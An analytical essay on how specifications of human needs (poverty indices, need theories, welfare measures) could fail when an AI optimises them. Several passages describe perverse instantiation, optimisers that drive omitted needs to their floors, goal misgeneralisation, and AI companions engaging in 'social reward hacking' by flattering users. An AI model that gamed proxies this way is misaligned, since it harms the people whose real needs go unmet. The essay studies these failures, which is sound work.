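# Testing a specification of human needs before an AI optimises it

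## What a specification of human needs contains and what a test of it examines

A specification of human needs is a formal statement that lists what people need, gives a way to measure each need, sets how much is enough, and combines the results for many people into a single score. Economists and statisticians have long written such statements, mostly to measure poverty. Anyone who wanted an AI system to look after people's needs would have to write one too, because a system that searches for good outcomes requires a way to rank them. The system would then act on the exact wording of the specification, including its mistakes.

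People can find some of those mistakes before any system acts on them. They can check the list for gaps, work out by hand which state of the world would score highest, have a computer search for strange high-scoring states, compare the scores with human judgments on hard cases, or let a system optimise under tight limits and watch what happens. All of these tests require a clear idea of what the specification contains and what would count as a failure.

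### Needs and wants

Research on AI alignment (making AI systems act according to human values) mostly starts from what people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist". Designers represent human values as preferences, write them as a utility or reward function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), and estimate that function from what people choose and what they say they like.

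Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, distinguishes needs from wants. A want comes from one person's tastes and surroundings, whereas a need is a goal that everyone shares, because anyone who goes without suffers serious harm. Gough counts a person as seriously harmed when she can no longer properly pursue her own idea of a good life, whatever that idea is; unhappiness alone does not qualify. Her preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on her attitudes, but her need for clean water depends on facts about her body and the water, just as a diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it.

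Two further properties of needs matter if a machine might optimise for them. First, needs can be fully met. Extra food improves health only up to a point, whereas the consumer in economics textbooks always prefers more goods to fewer. Second, meeting one need does not make up for neglecting another, so more schooling does not help someone who is starving.

The main argument for targeting needs rather than wants is that wants adapt. People who have long been deprived lower their desires to what they can get, so a system that fully satisfied those desires could leave them as deprived as before. The usual objection is that somebody has to draw up the list of needs, which critics call paternalist at best. Gough replies that expert knowledge about what harms people must be combined with the practical knowledge of those whose needs are at stake. But he excludes the general character of the basic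 needs from negotiation between the two, so his reply covers how to meet needs, while theory still determines the list.

People do not always want what they need, and sometimes want what harms them, so a machine learning system cannot reliably infer their needs from their behaviour. Somebody therefore has to write the needs down, and can get them wrong.

### Three lists

The list that Gough defends comes from *A Theory of Human Need*, which he wrote with Len Doyal in 1991. They asked what a person must have to pursue any goal, and identified two basic needs: physical health and autonomy. Autonomy is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental health, an understanding of one's own culture, and real opportunities to act.

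Eleven intermediate needs come below health and autonomy. Six mainly serve health: food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and health care. Five mainly serve autonomy: security in childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security, and education.

Doyal and Gough adopted the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef's distinction between needs and satisfiers, the things that meet them. Everyone needs food and shelter, but cuisines and houses differ from place to place. A specification that demanded brick houses would treat one satisfier as the need, and an optimiser would build them even where another kind of dwelling served people better. Doyal and Gough link the two through properties of satisfiers that serve the same function in every culture. Their example is calories. Rice and bread are different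 satisfiers, but both contain calories, and a given group of people needs a certain number a day.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, has a shorter list of psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling able to get things done) and relatedness (feeling cared for, and mattering to others). Gough takes the overlap with his own list as support because the two groups worked independently. But the lists overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Doyal and Gough define autonomy as an ability, whereas self-determination theory defines it as regulating and endorsing one's own actions. A well-informed person with plenty of options may still feel that her life is not her own. Autonomy would therefore have to be measured differently for each list, and an optimiser would respond to whichever measurement was used.

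### The five pieces of a specification

None of these lists can yet score anything. To get from a list to a needs specification, meaning a formal object that scores states of the world by how well people's needs are met, its authors have to settle several more things. The finished object has five pieces:

1. the list of needs;
2. an indicator for each need, that is, a measurable quantity that stands for it, such as calories for nutrition;
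3. a threshold for each indicator, the level at which the need counts as met;
4. a rule for adding up over needs, people and time;
5. the population and the period that the score covers.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) illustrates all five. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. According to the latest edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, live in acute multidimensional poverty. This edition keeps the structure that Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, with ten indicators in three dimensions. Each dimension carries a third of the weight, divided equally among its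 indicators.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household counts as deprived if … | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any member under 70 with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the household in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no eligible member has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-aged child is out of school before the age for completing class 8 | 1/6 |
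| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with solid fuel such as dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | it has no safe water, or the round trip on foot takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the floor, roof or walls are of inadequate material | 1/18 |
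| Living standards | Assets | it owns no car or truck, and at most one of: radio, TV, telephone, computer, animal cart, bicycle, motorbike, refrigerator | 1/18 |

The index's thresholds are low because it measures acute poverty. An adult counts as undernourished when her body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is below 18.5. A household meets the schooling threshold if one member has six years of school. Gough would set the thresholds much higher. For health and autonomy, he would use the best level that people anywhere in the world have reached. For the intermediate needs, he would use the point where further improvement stops adding to health or autonomy, though he concedes that this point is hard to find in health care, where huge sums can still buy marginal gains. Two specifications with the same list of needs and the same indicators can therefore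 require very different living conditions.

Adding up happens in two steps. First, each person receives a deprivation score, which UNDP's *Technical Note* (2025) defines as the sum of the weights of the indicators in which that person is deprived. A person whose score reaches one third counts as poor. Second, the index combines the share of people who are poor, H, with the average score among the poor, A:

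$$\text{MPI} = H \times A = \frac{q}{n} \times \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in \text{poor}} s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{poor}} s_i$$

Here *n* is the number of people, *q* the number of poor people and *s* the deprivation score. The second factor can change the ranking of countries. In the 2025 results, a larger share of people were poor in Tanzania than in Senegal (47.2 against 45.1 per cent), but poor people in Senegal were deprived in more of the weighted indicators on average (50.2 against 46.9 per cent). Senegal therefore has the worse index, 0.226 against 0.221.

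The last form of the formula also shows that people below the one-third cut-off add nothing to the index, whatever they lack. A household that has an undernourished member, cooks on a wood stove, shares a toilet and owns only a radio from the assets list scores 3/18 + 1/18 + 1/18 + 1/18, exactly one third, so everyone in it counts as poor. If the household gets a bicycle, its score drops to 5/18, about 28 per cent. Alkire and colleagues would then class its members as vulnerable to poverty, and their contribution to the MPI would fall to zero even though one of them is still just as undernourished.

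The weights also imply that one need can be traded for another. One deprivation in nutrition counts for as much as three in living standards, so improvements in fuel, water and electricity can offset a new case of hunger. This contradicts Gough's claim that needs do not substitute for one another. Alkire and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that the three dimensions are roughly equally important for policy. That value judgment is sensible enough for a headline figure, but it would need a much better defence if a machine could use the weights as an exchange rate without limit.

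The fifth piece is easy to overlook. The index covers only developing regions, and the surveys behind it date from different years. A child's death stops counting five years after it happens. In the 2026 update, the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million, the first rise since the index began in 2010. But UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of that to updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey. Part of the rest arose because successive surveys covered different indicators.

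It would be unfair to blame the MPI for all this, because its makers built it to measure poverty, not for a machine to optimise. UNDP (2025) describes its uses as comparing countries, regions and groups within a country, and complementing poverty measures based on income. The bicycle is a reasonable indicator for those purposes, since households in an ordinary survey that own more of the listed items tend to be better off in other ways too. The MPI's makers can also correct it, as they did in 2018 when they changed the definitions of five of the ten indicators. Correcting a goal that a powerful system is already pursuing may be much harder.

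### A village of five people

Calculations with ten indicators and 108 countries are unwieldy, so a small invented example also helps. Five people in a village hold 20, 50, 80, 90 and 150 units of a necessity such as grain, and each person needs 100.

The list has one entry, the indicator is the number of units a person holds, the threshold is 100, and the population is the five villagers on a single day. Four of the five fall short, by 80, 50, 20 and 10 units, for a total of 160. The fifth has 50 to spare. The village holds 390 units and would need 500 for everyone to reach the threshold, so someone must go short however the grain is shared. Who goes short depends on the rule for adding up, which the description so far leaves open. Economists have proposed several such rules, which give priority to different people.

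### What an optimiser does with a specification

An optimiser is any system that searches for and brings about states that score highly on a specification. An AI system can be an optimiser, and so can a ministry with a target to meet, though a weaker one. The optimum is the highest-scoring state or policy the optimiser can reach, so it depends on what the optimiser can do. A ministry that can only hand out grain and a machine that can also alter the records have different optima under the same specification.

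A written specification of human needs is a proxy for the true value its writers meant to express. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy that tracks the true value in ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the proxy hard.

A perverse instantiation occurs when the optimum satisfies the wording of a specification but defeats its purpose. Pablo's *Perverse instantiation*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the satisfaction of an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions, and takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of Bostrom's examples, the programmers give a system the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The system may understand that the programmers hoped for amusement, but the goal they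 gave it was about smiles. The household with the bicycle is a milder case of the same thing. An optimiser set to lower the MPI at low cost would look for households like that one, just above the line, and giving them bicycles would be one of its more effective options.

### A wrong specification, or a system that does not follow it

Suppose an AI system has run the village for a year and one of the five people is starving. The specification may be wrong, so that the system satisfied it without meeting the villagers' needs. Or the specification may be correct and the system may have pursued something else. AI researchers sometimes call the first fault outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. The two faults need largely different remedies, because rewriting the specification does not help if the system was never following it.

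It is easy to forget the second fault, because people commonly speak as if training a system on an objective gave it that objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and explain why it fails. Write *L(f)* for how badly a model *f* does on the objective across all the situations it will meet in use, with lower values being better. Let *f\** be the best model possible and *f̂* the one that training actually delivers. The assumption is that *f̂* does as well as *f\**. The distance between them splits into three parts:

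$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

Approximation error arises because a model of finite size cannot represent every function, and the best one may be among those it cannot represent. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a finite and often biased sample of situations. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best fit to that sample.

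Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, so all must be zero for the assumption to hold. This is slightly too strong, because the optimisation error is negative when a developer stops training early and gets a model that does better on fresh cases than the best fit to the sample would have done, as sometimes happens. But their conclusion still holds, because the sum of the errors cannot be negative and no realistic training run brings it to zero.

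The conclusion is also rather weak by itself. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand violates the assumption too, and it may still do its job well. It matters how large the errors are and where they fall. Estimation error is the worrying part here because it can change what the system learns to aim at. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs, associates them with foliage, and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background. Insects and leaves appeared together in the training photographs, so the model could not learn from them which of the two mattered.

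The corresponding failure in a system that acts is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the specified one during training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers typically describe this as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended. That description is too coarse for testing a specification, because the mismatch can come from a bad specification as well as from bad learning. Comparing what the system pursues with what the specification rewards isolates the learning.

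In one version of the village example, every delivery of grain during training raised the receiving household's stock, so a system that aimed to raise stocks would have behaved the same as one that aimed to make deliveries. Training produced the second kind. Then the roof of the poorest villager's store leaks, and the grain rots away as fast as it arrives. The fault lies with the system, which keeps delivering grain even though her stock stays at 20 units and the specification correctly gives the village a poor score. In another version, the grain turns mouldy but stays in the store. The count reaches 100 units and the score improves, but she still starves. The system did what the specification rewarded, so the fault lies with the indicator, which counts inedible grain.

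The first step after a bad outcome is to score it on the specification itself. If it scores high, the specification is at fault. A low score is less conclusive, because the optimiser may have had the right goal but been too weak to do better. The two faults can also hide each other. A weak optimiser may never find the perverse optimum of a bad specification, and the trial will then look like a success until a more capable optimiser is used.

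A system with real power over people's lives changes the situations it has to deal with. Maier and colleagues point to recommendation systems, whose suggestions change what users do and therefore the data. A system that managed food, housing and schooling would presumably change far more, and its training sample would go out of date partly because of its own actions. If the system pursues the specification faithfully in its first month, that is therefore limited evidence that it will still do so in its twelfth.

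The tests differ in which faults they can expose. Working out by hand what would best satisfy the specification involves no trained system, so a perverse result points to a fault in the specification alone, and a result with no such problem is no evidence that a system trained on the specification will follow it. A trial with a trained system can expose both a faulty specification and a system that fails to follow it. To tell these faults apart, whoever runs the trial has to record both the specification's score and how the people actually fared.

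## Checking that no need is missing and that each indicator measures its need

Leaving a need off the list does more damage when an AI optimises for the list than when a statistician uses it to measure poverty. The statistician gets an incomplete picture, but the AI may take resources away from the missing need to score better on the others.

### What happens to a need that the list leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out in a simple mathematical model. A state of the world consists of L attributes, each a number measuring something a person cares about. Her utility, meaning how good the state is for her, rises whenever any attribute rises. But raising any attribute takes more resources, and states that need more than a certain amount are out of reach. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot drop.

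The person cannot change the world herself, so she gives a robot the job and a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot moves through the reachable states until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

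In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

Suppose, using invented values, that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a utility of 18, and that no attribute can drop below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through the state where all four equal 5. Utility there is 20, the best possible, and anyone who stopped watching at that point would have seen only improvement. But the proxy score is only 10 and can still reach 14.1, so the system continues until revenue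 and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility ends at 14.1, well below the initial 18.

Their main theorem goes further and gives conditions under which the robot pushes utility below any chosen level, however low. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that either exceed the available resources or are worse than the chosen level, a condition called compactness. Under further technical assumptions, this holds when, for example, each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses than the unit before. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum possible value.

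The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that these conditions are too weak in one way and too strong in another. They are too weak because the floor may not be low enough for optimisation to reduce overall utility. In his example, a person cares equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy covers only happiness. Given the costs he assumes, the optimiser always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Utility is the sum of the two, so it falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2.

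They are too strong because compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and Neth sees no reason why having a worst value should prevent the problem. Needs may well have one, if the worst that can happen to the five villagers is that they all die.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some missing attribute is above its floor today and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Since the optimiser drives missing attributes to their floors, the result must be worse than today. Gough's claim that needs do not substitute for one another implies something close to this condition. If the village's specification covers grain but omits medical care, and no amount of grain makes up for having no medical care, the villagers end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

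Thresholds offer some protection that the model leaves out. The proof assumes that more of a listed attribute always raises the proxy score, but a needs specification can stop rewarding grain once everyone has enough. The optimiser then gains nothing by dismantling the clinic. This village is short of grain, however, so the optimiser still has an incentive to dismantle the clinic as long as its land could grow more. Even if the village had enough grain, the specification would give the optimiser no reason to keep the clinic open.

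One remedy is to have the optimiser hold everything outside the list constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that improving a suitably built proxy then improves utility. But as Neth points out, this requires measuring all those other things, and the proxy was used because they are hard to measure.

Checking that the list of needs is complete will not reveal every fault in the specification. Neth notes that a proxy can include every attribute but still have a simpler form than the truth, for example by weighting all needs equally when some matter more than others.

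### Tests of the list

Self-determination theory has unusually explicit rules for what counts as a need. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, set out nine criteria, five of which they treat as fundamental:

- The need concerns psychological rather than physical functioning.
- It is essential: meeting it contributes to well-being, and frustrating it predicts ill-being.
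- It is an evolved part of human nature.
- It is distinct, and does not arise merely because some other need has gone unmet.
- It is universal, whatever a person's culture or personality, and whether or not she values it.

The other four criteria follow from these. A need should affect many areas of life, involve concrete experiences that people can describe, influence what they seek out, and help explain why some surroundings are good for people and others bad.

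Several plausible candidates for additional needs have failed. Self-esteem is not distinct enough, because it mostly follows from how well the three accepted needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) are met. Beneficence, the sense of having a good effect on others, looked promising until researchers tested its opposite. People who felt that they harmed others did worse, but that feeling predicted nothing beyond what frustration of the three accepted needs already predicted. Novelty and morality have passed their first tests, but Vansteenkiste and colleagues advise patience before adding either.

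That caution makes sense for a psychological theory, which benefits from a short list, but less so for a needs specification, because an optimiser may sacrifice whatever the list omits. Vansteenkiste and colleagues, for example, regard the desire for security as typically a response to the frustration of other needs, whereas Doyal and Gough list physical and economic security among their intermediate needs. Even if Vansteenkiste and colleagues are right about where the desire comes from, an optimiser might trade away people's security unless the specification protected it. So a candidate need should probably stay on the list until someone shows that losing it does no harm. The drawback is that every unnecessary item diverts resources from the necessary ones.

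Large surveys provide evidence on whether needs are universal and independent of one another. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used Gallup World Poll data from 60,865 people in 123 countries to test the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. In that hierarchy, people pursue food and shelter first, then safety, belonging, esteem and finally self-actualisation (realising their potential). According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, autonomy, competence and relatedness each had their own association with well-being, and most of these associations remained when Tay and Diener controlled for income and for needs such as food, safety and respect.

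Maslow's ordering of needs held up less well. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world* (2011), Diener reports that people can have good relationships and self-actualisation even when their basic and safety needs are not fully met. Different needs were also associated with different kinds of well-being. This is a reason not to leave the "higher" needs out of a specification on the grounds that they only matter once basic needs are met.

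*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies. In the first, of 685 adolescents in Belgium and China, autonomy and competence each predicted well-being. In the second, of 1,051 people with an average age of 20 in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru, satisfaction of each of the three needs predicted well-being, and frustration of each predicted ill-being. The effects were equivalent across the four countries. Chen and colleagues also report that the effects did not depend on how much a person wanted that need satisfied, which is some of the best evidence for separating needs from wants.

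Surveys like these show that people do better on average when a need is better met. But calling something a need also implies that people cannot do well without it. The usual statistical method, regression, cannot test this, because it allows plenty of one thing to make up for a lack of another. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, used necessary condition analysis instead. They plotted each person's need satisfaction on the horizontal axis and an outcome, such as energy at work, on the vertical axis. If the need is necessary, the upper left corner should be empty, because nobody with low need satisfaction scores high on the outcome. The effect size *d* is the empty area as a share of the whole plot, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is the smallest value that matters in practice.

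They studied 550 full-time employees in Germany at one point in time, and 417 in Britain and the United States, whose outcomes they measured two weeks after their needs. Each cell below gives the German effect size first.

| Outcome | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation (working because it is enjoyable) | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.12 |
| Identified regulation (working because it seems important) | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.37 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
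| Vigour at work | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.16 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.11 / 0.11 |

All of these results except the one for autonomy and identified regulation in Germany are statistically significant, but some depend on very few people. In the German sample, the effect of competence on intrinsic motivation rose from 0.03, which chance could easily explain, to 0.21 after Ding and Kuvaas removed three outliers. In the other sample, autonomy showed no effect on life satisfaction until they removed one person out of 417. They disclose these exclusions and defend them on the grounds that a theory about people allows a few exceptions. Still, somebody who reports a satisfying life with little autonomy at work would refute a strict claim of necessity, unless she misread the questions. The results for autonomy on intrinsic motivation and vigour are more convincing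 because they needed no exclusions in either sample.

The same analysis gives candidate thresholds. In Germany, nobody reached the highest level of intrinsic motivation with less than 3 out of 5 for autonomy, 3.5 for competence or 3 for relatedness. Copying these numbers into a specification would be a mistake, because they come from the rare people who reached the highest level with the lowest scores. Most people with those scores had lower motivation, so an optimiser that brought everyone exactly to the minimum would leave most of them below the highest level.

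All these studies judge needs by how people say they feel, so they are unreliable for deprived people who have lowered their expectations. A questionnaire also covers only the needs its writers thought to include. Researchers partly get around this by asking open questions, such as what made a recent experience satisfying. Public surveys of what nobody should have to go without can also suggest further needs. Neither method will find a need that people have never had to think about because they have never lacked it, such as breathable air for most of history.

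### Tests of an indicator

Once the list is settled, each need requires an indicator, and psychologists have standard ways to check one.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same need agree. If a questionnaire measures relatedness, people who score high on it should also have friends who report being close to them. Two measures don't necessarily agree because they share a name. A review of need scales, *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, describes two questionnaires that are both presented as measures of "basic needs" but differ substantially in content, because one is based on self-determination theory and the other on Maslow.

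Discriminant validity means that an indicator does not measure something else, such as another need or a generally cheerful mood. Food spending would be a poor indicator of nutrition if it rose with income whether or not anyone ate better. For psychological needs, researchers test whether questionnaire answers cluster by need. Ding and Kuvaas found that a model with a separate factor for each need fitted their data better than the alternatives. But they also cite Sánchez-Oliva and colleagues (2017), who concluded that the questions about autonomy mainly measure how satisfied people are with all their needs together. If so, an optimiser could raise the autonomy score by giving people pleasant colleagues, without giving them more say over their work.

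An indicator should also register when somebody actively thwarts a need. Lacking close friends is different from being bullied, but early questionnaires put both on one scale. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe studies of athletes in which frustrated needs predicted burnout and eating problems better than low satisfaction alone. A specification that measures only satisfaction could miss part of this harm.

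Measurement invariance means that people whose needs are equally well met get the same score, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of how a person answers a question makes this precise:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

*x* is her answer, *η* is how well the need is actually met, *λ* is how strongly the answer responds to *η*, *τ* is the answer she would give when *η* is zero, and *ε* is random error. If *λ* differs between two groups, the same improvement moves their scores by different amounts. If *τ* differs, one group scores lower even when the need is equally well met in both.

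Suppose people in two villages have the same autonomy, but modesty lowers every answer in one village by half a point. If the threshold is 3.5, that village scores 3.2 instead of 3.7, and the optimiser sends it help that others need more. Chen and colleagues found evidence that their scale works equivalently in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru. But their respondents were mostly young, so a specification that also covered children or the very old would need its own checks.

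### When an optimiser pushes on a valid indicator

Goodhart's law applies even to an indicator that passes all these tests, because the tests rely on correlations observed when nobody was trying to raise the score.

Suppose a questionnaire score depends on how well a need is met, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and on other factors, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the score and the need is then about 0.89, which most researchers would consider excellent. Suppose also that raising the score by meeting the need costs ten times as much as raising it by changing something else, such as how people interpret the question. An optimiser with a fixed budget will spend all of it on the cheaper method, which raises the score without meeting the need any better. The correlation of 0.89 was accurate, but it measured how the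 score and the need varied together across people before anyone intervened.

Researchers check that *τ* in the equation is the same in Belgium and Peru, but the optimiser may be able to raise *τ* everywhere. Invariance matters most between the world before optimisation and the world after it, and nobody can survey the world after optimisation in advance. Institutions do something similar when they game their targets, though they usually have less ability to change how people answer.

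The theorem about missing attributes also applies to indicators, because an indicator is a different attribute from the need it stands for. Neth points out that the theorem requires only that the proxy score rise with the attributes in the proxy, so it also covers proxies that merely correlate with what people care about. A need that is represented in a specification only by its indicator is therefore a missing attribute, and the optimiser will reduce it whenever doing so frees resources to raise the indicator.

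Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, simulated how this can happen. A simple artificial agent wanders around a grid and tries to meet Maslow's five needs in order. Some squares meet a need, and each of these has a salience (how strongly it attracts the agent) and a rate at which it satisfies the need. At the start, the squares that attract the agent most also satisfy it fastest. To maximise engagement (the time the agent spends meeting needs), an optimisation process then changed the number, salience and satisfaction rate of the squares for belonging. At first, engagement and flourishing (the number of needs met) rose together. Then the process filled the grid with squares that attracted the agent strongly but satisfied it slowly, so engagement kept rising while flourishing fell.

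The simulation shows that a correlation can hold early and break later. It is weak evidence of how often this happens to people, since Lehman chose the rules and describes the results as intuitive given his assumptions. The agent also follows Maslow's hierarchy strictly, so trouble with belonging blocks the needs above it. If human needs are as independent as Diener's findings suggest, trouble with one need would affect the others less.

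AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, could produce the same pattern outside a simulation. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Training a system to please its users may be enough to make it flatter them, even if neither the company nor the system intends this.

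A specification might measure relatedness by asking people whether they feel close to someone who cares about them. Suppose a woman who lives alone scores 2.4 out of 5 and sees friends for six hours a week. The optimiser gives her an AI companion that is always available, remembers everything and never argues. Three months later she scores 3.8, above the threshold of 3.5, but sees her friends for only one hour a week. The question worked well in the population that researchers used to validate it because people who felt close to someone nearly always had someone. The companion made her feel closer to someone even though she spent less time with her friends.

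Kirk and colleagues suggest how such a change could sustain itself. Loneliness often precedes a strong attachment to an AI, and someone used to a companion that never disagrees may become worse at handling disagreement with people. That could make relationships with people harder and the companion more attractive. They argue mainly from psychological theory and users' accounts rather than trials, so it is still unknown how often companions displace human company. They also acknowledge that companions can relieve loneliness, and a companion may be a clear improvement for someone who has no friends.

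It is also debatable whether the indicator failed. Self-determination theory treats relatedness as something a person feels. If the woman really feels it, her score of 3.8 is correct, and any fault is in the specification's definition of the need. Doyal and Gough's list calls for close relationships, and by that definition she has lost most of what she had. Vansteenkiste and colleagues take an intermediate view, that relatedness involves reciprocity and may include giving as well as receiving. It is unclear what she can give a companion that needs nothing from her.

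Her specification could therefore include a second indicator, such as hours spent with other people. The two indicators would have matched before the companion arrived, so a gap between them afterwards would be a warning. But adding the second indicator to the score gives the optimiser a reason to raise that one too. It could arrange six hours a week of company that nobody enjoys, while the companion supplies the feeling of closeness.

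## Working out by hand what the specification would recommend

The AI companion and the joyless company are guesses about what an optimiser might do with a measure of relatedness. When a specification is simple enough, a person can work out the optimum with pen and paper instead of guessing. Welfare economists have done this with poverty and development measures for decades, mostly to advise governments on how to spend a limited budget, and some of their answers are ones no government would want.

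The procedure is a loop:

1. State what the optimiser can change and what limits it.
2. Solve for the option with the best score.
3. Describe that option in ordinary words, without the terms of the specification.
4. Ask whether anyone would want it.
5. If nobody would, repair the specification and go back to the start, because the repair changes the optimum too.

### Which of the poor get the grain

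In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of poverty measures that researchers still use widely:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{poor}}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*N* is the number of people, *z* is the threshold and *y_i* is what person *i* holds, so the fraction is her shortfall as a share of the threshold. Lower scores are better. The exponent α sets how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one. When α is 0, every shortfall counts as 1, and the measure is the headcount, the share of people who are poor. When α is 1, it averages the shortfalls, counting everyone who isn't poor as zero. When α is 2, it squares the shortfalls before averaging them, so someone who lacks 80 per cent of what she needs counts 64 times as much as someone who lacks 10 per cent.

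Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how a planner would spend a fixed budget to lower each measure as far as possible. Their planner can give any amount to any poor person, cannot take anything from anyone, and has too little to end poverty. If α is below 1, the planner starts with the richest of the poor and lifts them to the threshold one after another. If α is above 1, the planner starts with the poorest and raises them to a common level below the threshold. If α is 1, every division of the budget gives the same score, as long as nobody receives more than her shortfall.

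The reason is in the slope of the formula. For α above 0, one more unit of grain lowers a poor person's term at the rate

$$\frac{\alpha}{z}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

With α at 2, this rate is proportional to her shortfall, so a unit of grain reduces the measure most when it goes to the poorest person. If α is between 0 and 1, the rate rises as the shortfall shrinks, and the largest reduction comes from giving the unit to whoever is just below the threshold. The headcount is an extreme case, because grain doesn't change it until someone crosses the threshold.

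In the village of five, who hold 20, 50, 80, 90 and 150 units and need 100 each, a budget of 30 units gives these results:

| α | Who gets the 30 units | Holdings afterwards | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to the person at 90, 20 to the person at 80 | 20, 50, 100, 100, 150 | 0.800 → 0.400 |
| 1 | any of the four poor people | depends on the division | 0.320 → 0.260 |
| 2 | all to the person at 20 | 50, 50, 80, 90, 150 | 0.188 → 0.110 |

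The plan for α = 0 halves poverty as the specification measures it, but it gives all the help to the two people who needed it least and leaves the hungriest woman as hungry as before. The plan for α = 2 gives her all the help and leaves all four people short.

Most people would probably choose the second plan for grain, since 50 units feed a person much better than 20. But the headcount is the better measure for a need that is all or nothing. For example, giving every patient half a course of antibiotics may cure nobody. The right value of α therefore depends on what the indicator measures, and a specification with several needs may require several values.

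The ban on taking things from people also matters more than it seems. Bourguignon and Fields note that without it, a planner who minimises the headcount would transfer income from the poorest to those nearer the line. With a budget of 60 in the village, 30 units lift the people at 80 and 90 to the line. The person at 50 needs another 50 units, but only 30 remain. An optimiser that could also take grain from the poor would make up the difference by taking the poorest villager's last 20 units, which would reduce the headcount to 1/5.

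### Two ways to repair the allocation

Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, combine the two ideas. They argue that being poor at all causes a fixed loss, in addition to the loss that grows with the shortfall. Their example comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that a day-labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A man a penny short of the price has no shirt and feels all of the shame. So each poor person's term is her shortfall raised to the power α, plus a constant δ.

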